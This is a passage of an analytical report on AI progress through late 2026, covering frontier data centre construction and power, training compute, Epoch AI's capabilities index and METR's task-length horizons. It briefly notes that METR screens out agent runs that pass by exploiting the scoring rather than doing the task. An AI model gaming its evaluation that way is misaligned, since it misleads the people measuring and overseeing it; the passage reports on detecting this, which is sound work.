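1.5 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a run that used only 8-bit operations would reach 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic.

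Either figure keeps pace with the trend in training compute. If compute grows 5× a year from the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, it reaches about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, close to the 16-bit result, and matches the 8-bit result in May 2027. By the end of 2027, the trend implies a training run of 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take 4.1 million H100-equivalents 100 days even with 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2, at its planned size of 1.82 million H100-equivalents, would need more than seven months to complete that run alone, with no other work.

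No company is likely to devote a whole site to a single training run. Three companies share Colossus 2, and each also has experiments to run and customers to serve. A single run can also span several sites, as when OpenAI used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes direct connections between the company's Fairwater data centres that let it train models across them. The size of the largest site therefore does not predict the size of the largest run or set a firm limit on it.

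### Announced and actual openings

Company announcements often overstate how much of a data centre is running. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that AWS's New Carlisle site became "fully operational" in October 2025. At the time, seven of 30 planned buildings were running, with 398 MW of IT power. The full site will draw 2.2 GW.

Colossus 2 also had less power running than announced when Elon Musk said in early 2026 that it had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's satellite image showed cooling for only 350 MW, and Epoch AI now estimates that 239 MW of IT power was running in January. The site's total power did not pass one gigawatt until around June.

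Microsoft came closer to its schedule at its Wisconsin site. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* reported that the company planned to start running hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips there in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the first building began operating on 16 April with the equivalent of about 180,000 of these chips.

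Hyperion has the longest delay, if early reports of Meta's plans were right. ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* reported in 2025, the year after work began, that the first 1.5 GW would open in 2026. Epoch AI, citing Meta, now expects the first phase in January 2028. Meta also says the cluster will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach that capacity.

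Independent forecasts have also been too early, though by less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November 2025 when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power. Epoch AI's later records give IT power, so the outcomes below assume that total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times as high:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
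|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not reached |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

The three sites that got there were two to four months late. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no further growth at that site, so the forecast for it was wrong about size as well as date. The November date for Abilene is an estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* cites Oracle's September statement that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and assumes that the last two followed at the same pace.

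### What is already settled about 2027

Epoch AI puts the average time to build a gigawatt site at 2.1 years, counting from the first land clearing to when total facility power reaches a gigawatt. By this measure, New Carlisle took about 25 months, Abilene 29 and Colossus 2 less than 16. SpaceXAI had a head start at Colossus 2 because it began with an existing building and bought the site of a former power plant nearby.

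A company that broke ground in December 2026 and matched the construction speed of Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt in March 2028. Any site that passes a gigawatt in 2027 is therefore very probably under construction already. Analysts can list the candidates now, although they may be wrong about when the sites will open and which chips they will use.

Most of the additions come early or late in the year. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents in February 2027 and Fairwater Wisconsin to double to 0.89 million that same month. Prometheus should grow in steps until July. Goodnight would be the next site to exceed Colossus 2, in October, and a site in Cedar Rapids built by the developer QTS would follow in November with 3.5 million.

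The Cedar Rapids projection already looks doubtful. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have 0.99 million H100-equivalents by mid-November, which would have made it one of the three largest in the world. At the end of that month it was not among the top five.

The largest site will probably stay near 1.8 million H100-equivalents until at least October 2027, about a quarter more than in November 2026. If the capacity of the largest site had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown about 2.7-fold in those ten months. A three-month delay, which has been normal in the past, would push the openings planned for October and November into 2028.

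Although the size of the largest site pauses, total capacity can keep growing. Many smaller sites are growing, and in June Epoch AI also expected an expansion at Abilene for Microsoft to reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027.

### Money, equipment and local opposition

In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. At that price, the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion. The model uses the same price per gigawatt for every chip and location, so its estimate for any one site is rough.

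Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives their plans for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total, up to $740 billion, would be an increase of 80%. It would pay for about 19 GW of IT power if all of it went into AI data centres, but it also includes other investment.

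These companies can no longer fund such growth from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders have so far been willing to cover the difference, as they were with Anthropic's $50 billion plan. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* describes a $27 billion deal that finances Hyperion off Meta's balance sheet, and puts the projected cost of the whole campus above $200 billion. Finance is therefore more likely to limit sites that have not begun than those due to open in 2027.

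Equipment can delay a site even when funding is available. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have permanent cooling for about 1,390 MW in February 2027, less than its planned 1,531 MW of IT power, so SpaceXAI would need mobile coolers to make up the difference.

Local opposition to data centres has become much stronger. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. The big sites for 2027 are already under construction, so the votes should mainly affect where companies can build for 2028 and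 later.

### Is power the binding limit before 2028?

Meta's Prometheus data centre is the clearest evidence that power is holding back computing. Meta put up weatherproof tents for computers there, and each group of tents has its own gas-fired power plant. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared video taken by a drone at the end of August 2026. In the southern group, the roof vents of four tents were warm and those of two were cold, and about 69% of the turbine capacity next to them was running. Twelve tents further north looked finished, but their power plants were not ready. Epoch AI expects six of these tents to lack a power plant until July 2028. Those six will hold about 175,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the site's planned capacity.

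Companies' efforts to avoid the grid also show how scarce quick connections are. Cleanview reports that Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. By May 2025 it was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for another 150 MW. For Colossus 2, SpaceXAI generates power across the state border in Mississippi and sends it to Memphis. The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reports that Mississippi regulators provisionally let the company run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit. Regulators may not give other companies the same permission.

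Elsewhere, the power was ready before the computers. At Abilene, the on-site power plant looked complete in March 2026, while the third and fourth buildings were not yet fully operational. In late July, the main substation looked complete while work continued inside the last four buildings. The gap is wider at Hyperion, where Epoch AI expects 1.8 GW of grid power to arrive in December 2026 and the data centre to open a year later.

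The United States also appears to have enough generating capacity for now. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the country's AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of national capacity. The same demand would take up about half of France's capacity and 90% of Britain's. A particular town may not have a spare gigawatt, but companies can choose where to build. They can also afford expensive power, because servers and networking account for about two thirds of a site's cost and bring in no revenue until they have electricity.

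Newer chips further ease the power limit because they do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that computing capacity in Omaha will grow 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, while IT power will grow by only two thirds. This growth is possible only if chip production, which was already constrained in 2025, can keep up.

On this evidence, power shortages can delay individual sites by a few months to two years, but they are unlikely to cap the industry's total computing capacity before 2028. OpenAI's plans are a harder test of this than most companies' plans. It expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, OpenAI must add about 10 GW in two years, more than eight times the total power of its Abilene site. Its next large Texas site, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate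 Shackelford*, should eventually have 1.4 GW of IT power but had none online in July 2026.

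## Benchmark indices and the cost of a given ability

More chips and power matter to a forecast only if they lead to more capable models. Test scores are the most plentiful evidence that they do, but few tests stay useful for more than a year or two. Researchers have to combine many tests to follow progress for longer.

### Why single benchmarks wear out

Most benchmarks soon become saturated, meaning the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still ranked the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the hardest tests it covered. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on that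 tier. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, lists the model's score as 97.6%, along with 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

Scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability. If test questions leak into the training data, a model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Developers can also target a test by training on similar tasks, or by submitting whichever version of a model does best on it. In 2025, critics said that Meta had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb a leaderboard and might have trained the model on test questions, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI also cites a study of the Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, in which training on data like the site's own improved results on tests derived from it. A high rank may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the site.

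Stanford HAI puts the share of invalid questions in nine widely used tests at 2% to 42%. Its chart labels these figures as precision among 50 flagged questions, so the share in a whole test is probably lower. Even a few percent matters when all the leading models score above 95%.

### How the index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link them. For example, a 2024 model can link a 2023 model to a 2026 model if it shares one test with the first and another with the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks for the current index.

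The method assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

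| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better, but it becomes saturated sooner.

Epoch AI's software fits all three numbers to the known scores at once. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores and isn't built into the method.

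Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It needed these fixed points because the test scores alone don't determine the scale. For example, adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

### What a point means

One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Other measures do not necessarily rise in proportion to ECI scores. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

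A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports early scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still have a low ECI.

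The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers reporting only their best results. Epoch AI can't correct for developers tuning their models to the tests, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

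### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fits another to the 13 reasoning models that did so between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the best models would take more than two years to go from 20% to 80% at the slower rate and about 11 months at the faster one.

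The size of the acceleration depends partly on where the first line starts. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out, and no other company's model passed 122 that year. Starting the line with such an exceptional model makes it rise more slowly. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to December 2021, found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but both analyses show that the pace roughly doubled in 2024.

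The scores are precise enough to establish a trend over two years, but often not precise enough to rank two leading models. Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and the width of that interval is equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release, and published a chart showing the model well above the company's earlier trend. The chart used Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, which applies an adapted version of Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are Anthropic's own, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

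Anthropic estimated the change of pace by fitting one line up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3-fold. By this estimate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress at the old rate. With the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rose only from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. The steeper estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. The chart also suggests a smaller jump, from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview, or about six months of progress at the old rate.

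One explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. If the largest training runs had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, they would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with the compute trend after a period when the best models were fairly small, which would produce a one-off gain rather than a lasting increase in pace.

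Another possibility is that Anthropic's developers tuned their models to the company's internal benchmarks, which they can see. This would raise the AECI more than a score based on outside tests. Epoch AI's table has no public score for Mythos Preview that could settle this.

The jump could also have been the start of a real acceleration. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, but it kept the details confidential. Whether AI has since begun to speed up the research is a separate dispute, and a capability index cannot resolve it.

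The next releases made a lasting change of pace look less likely. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend in Anthropic's index, and its public score of 155.9 was 4 points below Epoch AI's line. This is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 was reportedly a smaller model. Fable 5, a better comparison, came out in June and scored half a point above the line, although its score also helped determine the line. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, it was 3 points above the line, or two and a half months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored within a point of Fable 5 and came out only 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

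### The records of autumn 2026

No model in Epoch AI's September table that came out after Fable 5 beat its score, but the autumn models passed it by a wide margin. GPT-6 Astra currently scores 169. Epoch AI's line, extended beyond its last data point, rises from 165.3 on 3 September to 167.7 on 5 November, so Astra is between 1 and 4 points above it, depending on which date is used. Astra's score is within the 90% prediction interval on either date.

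Claude Fable 5.2 stands out more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 174. On its release date, 9 November, that was about 6 points above the trend line, which stood at 167.9, and roughly level with the upper edge of the interval, at 173.9. At the old rate, the line would not have reached 174 until mid-April 2027, about five months after the release.

Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days, so the result no longer depends on one company's methods or choice of training tasks. It still depends on one index, and estimates for new models can change considerably. Epoch AI first gave Astra a score of 166 and has since raised it to 169.

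In early November Epoch AI also changed its calculation to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, recommends the method because its estimates of uncertainty are better justified. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. However, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how the method treats perfect scores. It cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99% corresponds to an ability 22 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% corresponds to 33 points. Results on other tests limit the effect on a model's overall score, but the choice of substitute value matters more as the best models saturate more tests.

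Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore reasonable evidence that the frontier moved faster than usual in autumn 2026, but they don't establish a new rate. Two or three more records equally far above the line would be much stronger evidence of one, but a quiet winter like the summer before it would bring the average back towards 14 points a year.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

Progress also makes existing abilities cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

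The cost in this example fell 750-fold, which is faster than the average. A decline of 13-fold a year would have cut it only 47-fold in 18 months, to about 0.6 cents. Earlier estimates also varied widely between tests and levels of ability. Epoch AI found annual declines from 9-fold to 900-fold, including a 40-fold decline in the cost of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

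Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's earlier estimate used the price per token, but a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much.

Better hardware explains only a small part of the decline. Even if customers received the whole 1.49× yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports, other causes, such as smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and lower profit margins, would still have to account for a decline of about 8.7-fold a year.

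Falling prices make AI practical for uses that were once too expensive. At the prices in Epoch AI's example, the cost of answering a million science questions fell from $300,000 in January 2025 to about $400 within 18 months. Some abilities also become available without a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

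Falling prices don't raise the highest level that AI can reach. A model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong still gets a quarter wrong when it costs almost nothing. Low prices sometimes let users get better results by running a model many times and keeping the best answer, but this works well only if they can check the answers cheaply. New abilities usually appear first in expensive models, and *The Price of Progress* attributes much of the progress at the frontier to models that cost more to run.

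Many users also care more about price than about having the most capable model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and recommends it mainly for long or difficult tasks. AI use can therefore grow quickly even in a year when the highest ECI score barely rises.

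## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon is measured in hours, so it is easier to picture than an ECI score and tempting to extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project has called the test behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. How much can be inferred from the chart depends on how METR produces each point.

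### Timing people and testing agents

METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours of human work. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, takes programmers about eight hours and requires speeding up a trading tool by writing custom code for NVIDIA chips while keeping all of the tool's functions.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and about four of them typically attempt each task. In the original study, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times,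 which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of 1, 2 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about 3.2 hours and the ordinary average is about 6.3.

METR has no reliable human times for some tasks, often because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-examination from UC Berkeley, puts the share of tasks with such substitutes at 29%.

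To test an agent, METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then launches six independent runs on each task in the main set, roughly 1,000 in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### From scores to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

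log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The logarithm on the left is natural. A higher *α* means a more able agent, and a higher *β* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the right-hand side by *β*, because human time enters as a base-two logarithm.

At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, and at 80% it is log 4, or 1.386. Solving for *t* gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

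50% horizon = 2^(*α*/*β*)

80% horizon = 2^((*α* − 1.386)/*β*)

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Both values follow from *α* = 4.01 and *β* = 0.565, and the same curve predicts success at any other length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
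| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An agent with a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. An agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent. Running an agent again therefore helps less than the curve suggests.

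### The trend and its revision

The original study, from March 2025, used 170 tasks. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to different software, which had a fairly small effect.

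The doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gave them, changed as follows:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old values. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

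A growth rate measured over a few months is especially sensitive to changes in the task set. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5, released 164 days later, had a horizon of 138 minutes, which is a doubling every 126 days. On the new tasks, their horizons were 60 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 89 days. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The same models' results on the new tasks would have supported a stronger conclusion.

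### Measured horizons

The main results on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 1.0–2.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
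| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January figures. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current values for those models may differ a little. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the exact number literally. The Mythos Preview figure is for an early version of the model.

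METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026, adding tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand and gives no confidence interval, but both numbers fit the earlier measurements. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 40-fold in the 19 months from February 2025 to September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months.

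### Testing the extrapolation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Over the next twelve months, doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to 3.3 hours (a factor of 2^(12/7)), and doubling every four months would have raised it to 8 hours (a factor of 2³). Opus 4.6, which came out at the end of those twelve months, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The models released just before and after it give similar results:

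| Model | Months after start | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 4 hours | 11.3 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

All three projections that assume a seven-month doubling time fall below the measured interval. Those that assume a four-month doubling time fall within it, though somewhat below the central estimates. Growth from one hour to 12 hours in a year is a doubling every 3.3 months.

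The starting value is uncertain too. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 1.8 hours and that of Opus 4.6 was 5.3, growth was only threefold and the seven-month trend would have been about right. For that to be true, the first estimate would have to be too low and the second too high, each by the full margin of its interval. This is unlikely, because METR used the same tasks for both models, so a fault in the tasks would tend to push both estimates in the same direction.

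The change of task set doesn't explain the result either. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, close to the 4.4 hours predicted by a four-month doubling time starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. However, the confidence interval on those tasks started at 1.8 hours, so the original tasks alone would not have ruled out the seven-month trend.

In March 2025 a forecaster had some reason to choose the faster rate, since METR had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. But the longer record still suggested that task length doubled every seven months. Even Cotra, who allowed for a faster trend, expected agents to complete tasks of only 24 hours by the end of 2026.

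### Few long tasks and guessed human times

The horizon estimates for the best models depend on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. An agent's measured horizon could therefore be too long or too short because someone misjudged how long a person would need.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, because an error as large as the typical difference between two people would make all of them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

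The slope is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's estimate by the same factor. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data can't rule out. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

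Other errors in the human times partly offset each other. METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. But METR believes its times are too long compared with those of professionals who already know the project.

Random errors in the task times weaken the measured link between length and success, so the fitted curve is too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that this makes 50% horizons too long for the most capable models and 80% horizons too short. A correction might lower the 50% horizons by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in the 50% horizons.

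### The shorter horizon at 80%

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that takes a lot of effort to check. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 5.5 times shorter than at 50%, and many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

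METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 25% longer than the previous record, held by Grok 4, and its 80% horizon also beat the previous record by 25%. If the ratio between the two horizons stays constant, a forecaster who requires 80% success should expect the same pace of progress but reach each milestone later. With a ratio of 5.5, the delay is about two and a half doublings, or ten months if each doubling takes four months. Errors in the human times may also explain part of the gap. METR's rough corrections would shrink a ratio of 5.5 to about 3.2.

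### The form of the curve

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing that amount to vary. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

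Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula did, on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original intervals. Leading models passed this range before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth from one hour to 12 hours doesn't depend on that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's general ability without converting it into human time, the results nearly matched METR's chart.

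The finding matters more for the future, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If the relationship has another flat stretch between, say, one week and one month, horizons could jump from one to the other with little improvement in the agents. A steep stretch would make progress appear to stall.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are easier for a computer to score than most work is, and its own research found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In the November update, models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this to training, because reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where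 success is vague or slow to confirm. If so, horizons on METR's tasks could keep growing faster than those on other work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between METR's scale and real work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, 80% horizons were 33 times longer on METR's scale than on OpenAI's real work, and 41 times longer than on Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale and about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

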